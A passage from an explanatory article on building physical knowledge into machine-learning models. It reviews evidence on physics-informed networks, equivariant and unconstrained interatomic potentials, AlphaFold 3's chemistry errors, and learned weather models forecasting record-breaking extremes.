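McGreivy and Hakim left physics-informed networks out of the count behind the 79% because researchers already knew that standard solvers beat them on forward problems, often by orders of magnitude in speed. Instead, they studied how articles report the networks' performance. In a random sample of 60 articles that applied physics-informed networks to fluid equations, only seven reported their efficiency relative to a standard solver, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 61 said so in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim infer that researchers tend to leave out unfavourable comparisons, though they acknowledge that their evidence does not prove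 this.

McGreivy had seen the same pattern as a doctoral student. After extensive tuning, he got a physics-informed network to produce a plausible solution to one simple equation from plasma physics, but he could not get a decent solution to a slightly harder one. He presented these failures only on a poster at a small conference.

Responses to the count differed. McGreivy reports that Lorena Barba, a professor at George Washington University, called it solid evidence for concerns about hype that computational scientists already had. Stephan Hoyer, whose team at Google Research had reached similar conclusions, said it summed up why he had moved on to weather and climate. Johannes Brandstetter, a professor in Linz and co-founder of a company that sells AI-driven physics simulations, argued that machine learning might do better on complex industrial problems. He also published a reply in the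 same journal, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024). His argument is compatible with the count, which covered mostly simpler problems, but it is still a prediction rather than a measured result.

Andersen and Matsubara's results show that physics-informed networks have become much more accurate since then. But they compared their method only with other networks, so the results do not show that it would outperform a good conventional solver with the same amount of computation. A conventional solver is still the safer choice for someone who needs a dependable solution to a known equation.

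### Unknown parameters and exact boundary conditions

The case for physics-informed networks is stronger when part of the problem is unknown. Suppose nobody knows the speed β, but a few sensors have recorded the dye. The builder can train β together with the network's weights, adjusting them to reduce both the mismatch with the sensor readings and the equation's residual. Researchers call estimating β from measurements in this way an inverse problem. The measurements also rule out the thin-layer solution, since an output of zero would not match the later readings.

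Conventional solvers can't solve such problems directly because they need β before they can start, so an engineer has to run them inside another procedure that adjusts β. With a physics-informed network, the same program handles both tasks with few changes. Researchers have used such networks to reconstruct blood pressure from scarce and noisy medical data. Doumèche and colleagues list uses in modelling lake temperatures, glaciers and the heating of buildings.

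This convenience doesn't mean the networks are more accurate. McGreivy and Hakim write that they have had some success on inverse problems but appear not to outperform grid-based methods, though McGreivy later called the comparison unresolved. The equation may also be incomplete. If it leaves out dye that seeps into the walls, no value of β fits both the equation and the sensor readings perfectly, and λ determines which of them the network violates more.

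Builders can improve the method by taking some of the knowledge out of the loss and putting it into the architecture. In the dye example, the builder can define the output as

û(x,t) = sin x + t × N(x,t)

where N is the network. At t = 0 the second term disappears, so the starting pattern is correct whatever the weights are. If the network also receives sin x and cos x as inputs in place of x, the two ends of the channel always agree. Two of the four terms in the loss are then unnecessary, and nobody has to decide how to weigh them against the residual.

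Deguchi and Asai (2025), in *Reliable and efficient inverse analysis using physics-informed neural networks with distance functions*, extend this idea to complicated shapes. They replace the factor t with a smooth function that is zero on the boundary and grows with distance from it. On a test equation in a square, the average error fell from 2.5% with a boundary penalty to 0.26% with exact boundary conditions. With other internal functions in the network, the improvement ranged from about twofold to nearly sixfold. They gave the boundary penalty a fixed weight of 1. A better weight might have narrowed the gap, but it would have been hard to find without knowing the solution. For inverse problems, they also pass the unknown quantity through an exponential function so that a physical constant such as a diffusion rate cannot come out negative.

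These guarantees cover only what the builder has put into the architecture, which here is the starting pattern. The equation in the interior is still a soft constraint, so N in the formula above can equal −sin x / t after t = 0.001. This makes the output zero and reproduces the thin-layer solution exactly.

For the moving wave, a builder could enforce the equation as a hard constraint too, by giving the network only x − βt as its input. Every possible output would then satisfy the equation. This method relies on a known general solution, which mathematicians don't have for most equations that engineers care about.

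### Finding solutions that simulations miss

Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, used physics-informed networks on a problem that is especially difficult for conventional simulation. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, an infinitely steep gradient, in finite time. Some singularities are unstable, meaning that the slightest change in the starting conditions prevents them. A conventional simulation makes small errors at each time step, and these grow until the simulation drifts away from the solution.

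The team rescaled space and time around the moment of blow-up so that the developing singularity became a fixed shape, which a network could represent without stepping through time. The researchers built known symmetries into the network's inputs and multiplied its output by functions that enforce the right behaviour near the centre and far away. They used the results of each round of training to guide the design of the next network. They found three unstable singularities for an equation describing flow through porous material and three for an equation related to atmospheric flow. They also found a fourth candidate for the second equation but had not validated it.

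Wang, Bennani and colleagues checked each solution by computing its largest residual on a dense grid of validation points, a stricter test than relying on the training loss, which averages over the training points. The largest residual was about 10⁻¹³ for two solutions of a simplified fluid equation, close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic, and between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁷ for most of the others. They also checked that each solution had the expected number of directions in which a small disturbance would destroy it. A follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), reports accuracy near the limits of the arithmetic for solutions with very steep slopes.

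Wang, Bennani and colleagues stress that they do not offer the networks as general-purpose solvers, and they claim no advantage in speed. Even a tiny residual does not prove that an exact solution exists nearby. Mathematicians establish that with computer-assisted proofs, which strictly bound every rounding error. Earlier, a physics-informed network was the first to find the shape of a stable singularity in a fluid beside a wall, and the mathematicians Chen and Hou then used a computer-assisted proof to show that the singularity exists.

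## Models of atoms and molecules: symmetry and energy conservation by design

For the moving wave, a builder could guarantee that the model obeyed the equation only because mathematicians know its general solution. Chemists have no such solution for most molecules, but they know several rules that hold for every arrangement of atoms and can build them into a network as hard constraints. Most of them did so for years, but some of the strongest recent models leave out part of this knowledge, and researchers disagree about what the drawbacks are.

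### What an interatomic potential predicts

An interatomic potential is a function that takes the positions and chemical elements of a group of atoms and outputs their potential energy. Quantum-mechanical calculations can compute this energy, but the time they take typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so twice as many atoms take about eight times as long. Researchers therefore run these calculations on many small structures and train a neural network on the results. The network is nearly as accurate and orders of magnitude faster, which makes it useful for designing materials and drugs.

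Most uses require forces as well as energies. Suppose two atoms share a bond that behaves like a spring, with the energy

V = ½k(d − d₀)²

where d is the distance between the atoms, d₀ the bond's resting length and k its stiffness. Stretching the bond raises the energy, so each atom feels a pull of strength k(d − d₀) towards the other. In general, the force on an atom at position r is the negative gradient of the energy:

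f = −∂V/∂r

The force on each atom points in the direction the energy falls fastest, and its strength equals how steeply the energy falls. A molecular dynamics simulation computes the forces, moves every atom a tiny step, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Rotating the two atoms does not change d, so it does not change V. Rotating any molecule also leaves its energy unchanged, because empty space has no preferred direction. The energy also stays the same if the whole molecule moves elsewhere, or if two atoms of the same element swap labels. But the forces on the atoms have directions, so they must rotate with the molecule. This property, where rotating the input rotates the output in the matching way, is called equivariance.

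Giving the network only distances and angles guarantees that the predicted energy does not change when the whole system is rotated. More elaborate designs keep vectors and higher-order tensors inside the network, and combine them only through operations that preserve the correct behaviour under rotation. These operations require a lot of computation, and the amount rises steeply with the level of angular detail.

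The gradient rule also guarantees that energy is conserved. If an atom travels round a closed loop, it returns to the potential energy it started with, so the forces do no net work on it. Suppose instead that a network predicts the force (−cy, cx) for an atom at the point (x, y), which is not the gradient of any energy function. This force pushes the atom anticlockwise round the origin, so each trip round a circle of radius r adds 2πcr² of energy.

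A conservative model rules out such forces by having the network output only an energy, which software then differentiates to get the forces. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) reports that this typically makes the model two to three times slower to run. Some builders avoid the slowdown by having the network output the forces directly, but this doesn't guarantee that energy is conserved.

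### Which symmetries data can teach

Instead of building in a symmetry, a developer can train the network on transformed copies of each structure, a method called data augmentation. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many copies each symmetry would require. They assume that the energy changes substantially when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the length of a short chemical bond.

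| Symmetry | Calculation | Copies of each structure |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | the original and one inverted copy | 2 |
| Rotation | 4π(4 Å)² / (0.1 Å)² | about 20,000 |
| Translation within a 10 Å cell | (10 Å / 0.1 Å)³ | 1,000,000 |
| Relabelling 30 neighbouring atoms | 30! | about 2.7 × 10³² |

For rotation, Bigi and colleagues place the outermost important atom 4 Å from the centre and count the 0.1 Å-wide patches on a sphere of that radius. This count is probably too low, because the other atoms can still rotate around the line from the centre to that atom. Including about 250 such rotations would give roughly five million orientations, more than the figure for translation. The count alone therefore doesn't explain why networks can learn rotation. They also point out that a large dataset already contains similar surroundings in many orientations.

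The figure for translation applies to a crystal made of identical repeating cells. A free molecule could be anywhere, so no finite number of copies would be enough. No dataset could cover every relabelling of the atoms either. But both symmetries are easy to build in. The network receives the displacements between neighbouring atoms instead of absolute positions, and it sums the neighbours' contributions so that their order doesn't matter. Nearly all modern potentials do this. The models that researchers call unconstrained lack built-in rotational symmetry, energy conservation or both, but they still contain some of the symmetries Sutton wanted to leave out.

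Transformed copies of a structure can illustrate symmetry but not energy conservation. Forces come from an energy function only if moving atom A affects the force on atom B exactly as moving B affects the force on A, for every pair of directions. Thirty atoms have 90 coordinates, so these effects form a 90-by-90 matrix, which must be symmetric. Bigi and colleagues count 8,010 conditions, one for each entry off the diagonal, but each condition equates two of those entries, so only 4,005 are independent.

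A developer could penalize any asymmetry during training, but computing the full matrix can take 90 extra passes for each structure, which is too much computation to be practical. Models that predict forces directly have to learn approximate energy conservation from similar structures in the training data.

### Three studies of built-in symmetry at scale

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with a very similar equivariant one, using colliding solid objects instead of molecules. The networks received the positions of three to ten objects at two successive moments and predicted their positions at a third.

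With little data, the equivariant transformer did much better. The ordinary one caught up when it trained on randomly transformed copies for thousands of passes through the data. But the equivariant transformer kept an advantage when both had practically unlimited data and the same computation. The lowest test loss for a budget of C operations was

ordinary transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

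The exponents determine how fast the loss falls as computation grows, and they differ by less than the margin of error. Over the tested range, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's. At its exponent, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. But these are idealized counts of operations. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time, partly because their equivariant code used the hardware poorly. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the advantage.

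Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained four kinds of message-passing network, in which each atom repeatedly collects information from its neighbours. The training data was 34 million molecular structures, each used once. The loss again followed a power law, F / C^γ, but the exponent γ differed between designs.

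| Network | Geometric information | Exponent γ | Fall in loss with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | relative positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | higher-order geometric objects | 0.403 | 60% |

The ordering was the same when measured by hours of training on identical hardware, which partly answers the objection about idealized counts. The exponents for data and model size also rose from the top of this table to the bottom, with the data exponent going from 0.31 for the plain network to 0.75 for eSEN.

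Ngo and Ravanbakhsh then tried to teach the plain network about rotation by adding a penalty to the loss: the errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This made rotation a soft constraint, like the equation in a physics-informed network. The penalty helped the network use additional data slightly better but did not change its exponent for computation. Since each training step now processed six versions of every molecule, the network did worse than before for the same computation.

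A different penalty worked better in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025). A small second network learns to predict how a transformer's internal description of a molecule should change when the molecule rotates, and training penalizes any mismatch. After training on a million molecules, the average force error was 255 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström), compared with 600 for the same transformer with ordinary augmentation. A constant internal description would satisfy this penalty perfectly, much as a constant output satisfied the rule about the walking man, but it would produce large errors in energy and force. The paper fitted no scaling exponents, so its result doesn't show that such a penalty would match built-in symmetry at larger scales.

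Bigi and colleagues tested whether a model without built-in rotational symmetry could match the best equivariant ones. Their network, PET, uses a transformer to process the connections between each atom and its neighbours. They trained a version with 730 million weights on large collections of materials and tested it on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable crystals. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed crystals and has a maximum of 1, was 0.924, compared with 0.925 for the equivariant model eSEN. Its error in predicting thermal conductivity was 0.119, compared with 0.170 for eSEN and 0.125 for NequIP, another equivariant model.

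On SPICE, a dataset of small molecules and protein fragments, a PET model with 190 million weights had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven parts of the test set and lower force errors on five. eSEN had lower force errors on the other two, water and amino acids surrounded by water.

### Why the studies reached different answers

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured how fast each design improves with more computation, whereas Bigi and colleagues compared finished models without estimating these rates. A design that improves slowly can still do well on a benchmark if it starts from a lower error or trains for longer.

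Much of the spread in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's exponents probably doesn't come from whether rotational symmetry is built in. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all enforce this symmetry exactly, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The plain network's exponent is only 0.031 below EGNN's. The networks also differ in how many atoms they process together and how finely they represent angles, which could explain most of the differences. PET can learn these relations between atoms without enforcing rotational symmetry, by letting all the connections around an atom exchange information. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because their training became unstable at larger scales.

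PET also made more passes through the SPICE data, 300 compared with the 100 that eSEN's developers reported. Bigi and colleagues estimate from running speeds that the two models needed similar amounts of computation, but they did not have eSEN's training times. They expect an unconstrained network to need more passes because it has to learn the symmetry as well as the chemistry. But more passes alone may not be enough. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of their data for 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting but left the plain network's exponent at about 0.14, and eSEN's lead continued to grow.

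Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh enlarged their models only until they filled the 40-gigabyte memory of a single graphics processor. In Bigi and colleagues' SPICE results, a small PET with 14 million weights had higher force errors than a small eSEN on six of the seven parts, while the large PET had lower errors on five. This suggests that PET improved more with size, but the two families did not grow by matched amounts, so the comparison is weak evidence about scaling.

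Pretraining also differed. Bigi and colleagues first trained their materials model to output forces directly, then trained it further with forces derived from the energy, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used direct forces throughout. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also did not test pretraining a network to remove noise from atomic structures. Orb, another model without built-in rotational symmetry, was pretrained this way, and they say their results are not directly comparable with that work.

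Brehmer and colleagues isolated the effect of symmetry best, because their two transformers had much the same design. They found a roughly constant advantage from symmetry. Their evidence is stronger than Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's evidence for a growing advantage, although it comes from colliding objects rather than molecules. Bigi and colleagues show that other choices can make up for lacking this advantage in practice.

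Speed also doesn't show whether it is better to build in symmetry. PET balances accuracy and speed well, but Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* that their new equivariant models reach leading speeds and take much less compute to train than before.

Building in symmetry can also exclude correct answers if the network carries too little angular detail. Equivariant networks usually limit this detail to save computation. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, tested this on the electronic structure of slightly disordered gold crystals, which takes fine angular detail to describe. Equivariant models with too little detail could not fit some parts of it at all. They fitted other parts on one structure, but on 99 new structures they often did no better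 than predicting zero. An equivariant model with enough detail generalized well, even with few weights, so the failure came from the limit on detail, not from the symmetry. PET has no such limit, but it obeys the symmetry only approximately. Abbott and colleagues found that larger versions of PET were both more accurate and closer to exact symmetry.

### Living with approximate rotation

Anyone can check a learned rotational symmetry by rotating a structure and comparing the predictions. The remaining error is usually small, but it can change the outcome of a calculation. Bigi and colleagues give the example of titanium, whose atoms form a cubic arrangement at high temperatures that is unstable at low temperatures. The forces in this arrangement cancel exactly by symmetry, so an equivariant model used to search for a stable structure leaves the atoms where they are. PET's small asymmetries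 push the atoms into a more stable arrangement.

In this case the error helped, but it can also cause software to misclassify a crystal's symmetry. Bigi and colleagues used PET to relax 256,963 crystals to a nearby energy minimum. With a strict tolerance of 0.01 Å, the software identified the original symmetry in 70% of them when PET derived its forces from the energy, but in only 16% when PET output the forces directly. A tolerance of 0.1 Å raised these figures to 88% and 81%, so most of the distortions were tiny.

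Users can reduce the error without retraining the model by averaging its predictions over a set of rotations. In a simulation, they can instead rotate the structure randomly at each step so that the errors do not accumulate in one direction. If they know a crystal's symmetry in advance, they can remove the parts of the forces that conflict with it. The PET scores on Matbench Discovery above include averaging over rotations, although only the error in the optimized structures changed much as a result.

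### Direct forces and runaway heating

Approximate energy conservation causes much worse problems. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti trained two versions of PET on liquid water, one that derived forces from the energy and one that predicted them directly. They measured the asymmetry of the matrix that describes how forces change as atoms move, on a scale from 0 (perfectly conservative) to 1. The direct version scored only 0.004. But the asymmetry faded more slowly with distance than the interactions did, so between distant atoms it could be about as large as the interaction.

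They then simulated water in isolation, where the temperature should only fluctuate around its starting value. With the direct forces, the water heated up by about seven degrees per trillionth of a second, a rate that would bring it from room temperature to its boiling point in about ten trillionths of a second. With Orb, a general-purpose model that had not been trained on this dataset, the water heated up ten times faster.

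A thermostat, a procedure that adjusts the atoms' speeds during a simulation, can hold the temperature down. One kind acts on each atom separately. At the strength needed to keep the temperature right, it slowed the movement of molecules through the water about fivefold, which cancelled the computing speed gained from direct forces. Another kind adjusts only the total energy of motion. With Orb, it kept the average temperature within one degree of the target, so checking only the average would not have revealed that the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

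In the water experiment, the direct version also had about 30% larger force errors on test data. This could have served as a warning, but test errors do not always provide one. The table compares two versions of PET that Bigi and colleagues trained mainly on inorganic crystals.

| Test | Forces from energy | Direct forces |
|---|---|---|
| Force error on Alexandria crystals, similar to the training data | 21.3 meV/Å | 12.5 meV/Å |
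| Force error on MD22 molecules, unlike the training data | 59.3 meV/Å | 93.0 meV/Å |
| Error in shear modulus, a measure of stiffness | 8.7 GPa | 23.0 GPa |

Direct forces were more accurate on familiar crystals but much less accurate on molecules. They also gave worse estimates of stiffness, which depends on how forces change as a crystal deforms. A developer who chose between direct and conservative forces by their errors on familiar data would have picked direct forces, which did worse in use. Bigi and colleagues conclude that models with direct forces often perform worse in applications even when their test errors are equal or lower. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti expect larger datasets and better models to reduce the problem, because the forces in the training data are conservative.

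Developers can still use direct forces to save time. They can train a model on direct forces first, then fine-tune it to derive its forces from the energy. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti matched the accuracy of an ordinary conservative model this way with much less training time. Developers can also use both kinds of force in the same simulation, with direct forces at most steps and a correction from the conservative forces at every eighth step. In Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti's tests, this gave practically the same results as using conservative forces throughout and took only about 20% longer than using direct forces alone.

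Simpler repairs fix particular errors. Software can subtract any net force or twist that a direct model predicts for an isolated molecule, and it can make the matrix of force changes symmetric before calculating vibrations. Even with these corrections, direct forces often gave noticeably different vibrations, and Bigi and colleagues still consider a conservative model safer for calculating them.

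### AlphaFold 3 without AlphaFold 2's geometry

In a larger example, developers removed geometric knowledge from models that predict protein structure. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It represents each amino acid as a rigid frame with side chains that can turn about their bonds, and its training included carefully tuned penalties for chemically impossible shapes.

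*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presents a single system that also handles DNA, RNA, ions and drug-like molecules. Frames designed for amino acids do not suit arbitrary molecules, and tests on AlphaFold 2 had shown that removing most of this machinery reduced accuracy only modestly. AlphaFold 3 therefore drops the frames, the penalties and all built-in rotational symmetry, and uses diffusion instead. During training, the program adds random noise to the atoms' positions and the network learns to recover the true ones. The network learns about bonds and angles by removing small amounts of noise, and about overall shape by removing large amounts. To make a prediction, the program starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step.

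AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold 2's successor for protein complexes, and it outperformed specialized programs on most other tasks. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that, for small molecules attached to proteins, AlphaFold 3 succeeded in about 81% of cases, compared with 38% for the best earlier learned method. Given the location of the binding site, AlphaFold 3 succeeded in over 93% of cases and a traditional physics-based program in about 60%. We cannot credit the gain to the removal of built-in geometry alone, because the architecture and training data also changed.

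Some of AlphaFold 3's errors break basic rules of chemistry. Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and the two can behave differently in the body. AlphaFold 3 is given the correct form as input, yet 4.4% of its predictions on a benchmark of protein–ligand complexes had the wrong handedness, even after Abramson and colleagues generated 25 candidates per complex and penalized wrong handedness when choosing among them. Built-in rotational symmetry would not have prevented this, because a network can predict the wrong mirror image and still rotate it correctly. Some predictions also contained overlapping atoms, and in extreme cases entire protein chains overlapped.

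The switch to diffusion also led the network to predict structure where none exists. Some parts of proteins have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 3 tended to fold them into compact, plausible forms. Abramson and colleagues reduced this by adding training data predicted by the older AlphaFold system, which drew such regions as long, loose ribbons. AlphaFold 3 usually marks the remaining invented structure as very low confidence, which helps people recognize it.

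### Altered binding sites

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, account for the forces that hold a molecule in place. One test used a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in the protein's pocket. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids touching ATP, first with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with bulky phenylalanine, and finally with amino acids with opposite chemical properties.

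All four systems kept ATP in its usual position after the first change. With phenylalanine filling the pocket, some shifted it slightly, but none moved it away from the site, and several predictions contained overlapping atoms. The researchers checked these cases with physical simulations:

| Binding site | Share of simulated time ATP stayed bound |
|---|---|
| Natural | 61% |
| Replaced with glycine | 42% |
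| Replaced with phenylalanine | 0% |
| Replaced with opposites | 0% |

The glycine results are only weak evidence of a fault, because ATP could still bind some of the time. The other two changes should have prevented it from binding at all.

Masters and colleagues repeated the three changes with AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand complexes. After each change, more than half of the ligands that the model had placed correctly in the natural protein stayed in the same position. Even among complexes with a confidence score above 80, between 42% and 52% of the ligands did so.

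The systems did respond to some changes in the ligand. When the researchers added methyl groups to glucose, which weakens its binding, Chai-1 moved the glucose away immediately and AlphaFold 3 moved it away gradually.

A likely cause is that these systems also look up related proteins and known structures in databases. Changing a few amino acids in a long sequence probably returns the same matches, so the network's input hardly changes. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports a related failure in predictions of the protein's own shape, including those of ESMFold, another structure predictor. AlphaFold 2's geometry would probably not have helped with the altered binding sites, because it described the shapes of amino acids, not the forces between a protein and a drug.

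Developers have since put some physical knowledge back. A 2025 update to Boltz-1 added a method called steering, which Boltz-2 also offers. While the network removes noise, hand-written formulas measure overlapping atoms, wrong handedness and distorted bonds in each partly formed structure. The program uses these measurements to push the atoms towards positions with fewer violations and to favour the better candidate structures. Steering requires no retraining and keeps the general-purpose network.

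Steering addresses AlphaFold 3's chemical errors more directly than the faults that Masters and colleagues' tests revealed. When the pocket's amino acids are replaced with glycine, the ligand overlaps with nothing and has normal bonds, so these formulas would not move it. When they are replaced with phenylalanine, the formulas could separate the overlapping atoms but still leave the ligand nearby. To predict whether the ligand would stay there, a program also has to estimate the energy of binding, which is why Masters and colleagues recommend checking important predictions with physical simulations.

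## Weather forecasting: learned models and physics on record-breaking events

Weather services have relied on physical simulations for decades, but learned models now forecast ordinary weather more accurately on most measures. Record-breaking weather is a harder test for learned models because the past weather they are trained on includes few or no examples of it. It also often does the most damage, because people prepare for what they have seen before. Studies published in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether learned models or physical simulations forecast it better.

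### The physics inside the training data

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in small time steps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the system that researchers usually treat as the standard. Its high-resolution forecast, HRES, is a single simulation with boxes about 9 kilometres wide in 137 layers. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 simulations from slightly different starting conditions, because small errors in those conditions grow until the forecasts disagree.

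A learned model replaces the equations of motion with a neural network that takes the state of the whole atmosphere and outputs its state 6 to 24 hours later. Feeding each output back in produces a longer forecast. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi all work this way. Hybrids such as NeuralGCM keep the equations.

Their training data do contain physics, though. Stations, balloons and satellites measure the atmosphere at scattered places and times, but the network needs a value for every box at every step. Developers therefore train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps. That model predicts the next few hours, software corrects the prediction towards the measurements, and the next prediction starts from the corrected state. Developers usually use ERA5, which ECMWF produced with an older version of its own model and boxes about 31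 kilometres wide. A simulation has therefore already fitted wind, temperature and pressure to one another in every state the network learns from. Most learned models also start each new forecast from a state that a physics-based model helped to produce.

As with the simulated ball throws, nothing in the finished network enforces this knowledge. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) show that networks can learn the patterns without the underlying law. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences in the air, so running the equations backwards amplifies every small error until the simulation blows up. Yet a network that the team trained on ERA5 to predict the previous day stayed skilful 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward-running counterpart.

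Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the data, which leave out small, fast motions. They also ran two versions of Pangu-Weather, one with 24-hour steps and one with one-hour steps. Small errors grew much more realistically in the one-hour version, but it was skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. More realistic physics did not improve the forecast here, although the one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error.

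### Records broken in 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, built the first large test of learned models on unprecedented weather. For every patch of land outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighbouring patches often broke a record in the same event.

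Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better than all three at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES had much less of this bias. The results for 2018 were similar.

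Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The equations in HRES have no such cap, because they apply equally at 35 °C and 45 °C. The team expected learned models that forecast probabilities to have similar difficulties, since they train on the same reanalysis.

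### A mean forecast and a 40-degree record

Two groups that later tested such models think the comparison with HRES was flawed. Suppose the record for a town is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 42 °C and an 80% chance of reaching 37 °C. A network trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the mean:

0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 37 = 38 °C

On days like this, the network never forecasts a record, although one in five of them sets one. When that happens, its forecast is 4 degrees too low. If the hotter outcome were 44 °C instead of 42 °C, the mean, which the network forecasts, would rise only from 38 °C to 38.4 °C, and the forecast would be 5.6 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin of the record even though the network has learned the exact probabilities. Underprediction that grows in this way is therefore weak evidence that the network's forecasts are capped.

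Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days can also reward forecasters for always predicting extremes. A forecaster who predicted 42 °C every time would have no error on those days, and the score would exclude the four days in five when the forecast was 5 degrees too high. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and ran a check that avoids it. They selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, keeping those in which both HRES and GraphCast predicted a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. They used the operational version of GraphCast, which its developers had fine-tuned on the analyses (estimates of the current weather) that HRES starts from. The check is good evidence that selection alone did not produce the original finding, but it covered only one learned model and far fewer cases.

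Averaging also doesn't explain the whole gap. If HRES drew its forecast at random from the same odds, it would be exactly right on one record day in five and 5 degrees too low on the rest. Its root mean square error on those days would be about 4.5 degrees, worse than the mean forecast's 4 degrees. So HRES must have had some other advantage on record days. It may predict extremes too often or have better information about when they will occur, or the learned models may be less accurate than an ideal mean forecast.

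Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, provide some of the numbers needed to choose between these explanations. Zhongwei Zhang also led the earlier study. They compared HRES with operational versions of three learned models on the records of 2022, scoring all four against the same analyses. In the table, "missed" is the share of actual records that a model did not forecast, and "false" is the share of its forecast records that did not happen. Both cover lead times from one to ten days.

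| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |

HRES forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, so part of its success on observed heat records came from forecasting them too often. Over-forecasting does not explain its results for cold and wind, where it forecast about the right number of records. For wind, HRES missed fewer records than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather and had a smaller share of false alarms, so it did better however one weighs the two errors.

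The ranking depended on the score. HRES generally came first when Biegert and colleagues counted only the errors on observed records. At longer lead times, it did considerably worse than the learned models under a score that also counts false alarms and can penalize them three times as heavily as equally large misses. A third method, which recalibrates each model's forecasts in the same way to measure how much information they contain, produced no consistent winner. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that used this third method, found learned models more informative in most settings for 2020.

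None of these scores suits every user. If opening cooling centres costs a tenth as much as the harm it would prevent, a city should open them whenever the chance of dangerous heat exceeds 10%. The 20% chance in the example is enough to act on, but a forecast of 38 °C doesn't show it. A learned model that outputs only a mean is therefore a poor basis for warnings, even if it has the lowest average error.

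### Forecasting the odds

Probabilistic learned models solve this problem by producing many possible futures. GenCast generates them by diffusion, the method AlphaFold 3 uses, and WeatherNext 2 uses small learned disturbances to vary its forecasts. On the day in the example, about 10 of the 50 forecasts in a good ensemble would show 42 °C.

Researchers often score such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. With a true chance of 20%, the average scores are:

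forecast 20%: 0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16
forecast 0%: 0.2 × (0 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0)² = 0.20
forecast 100%: 0.2 × (1 − 1)² + 0.8 × (1 − 0)² = 0.80

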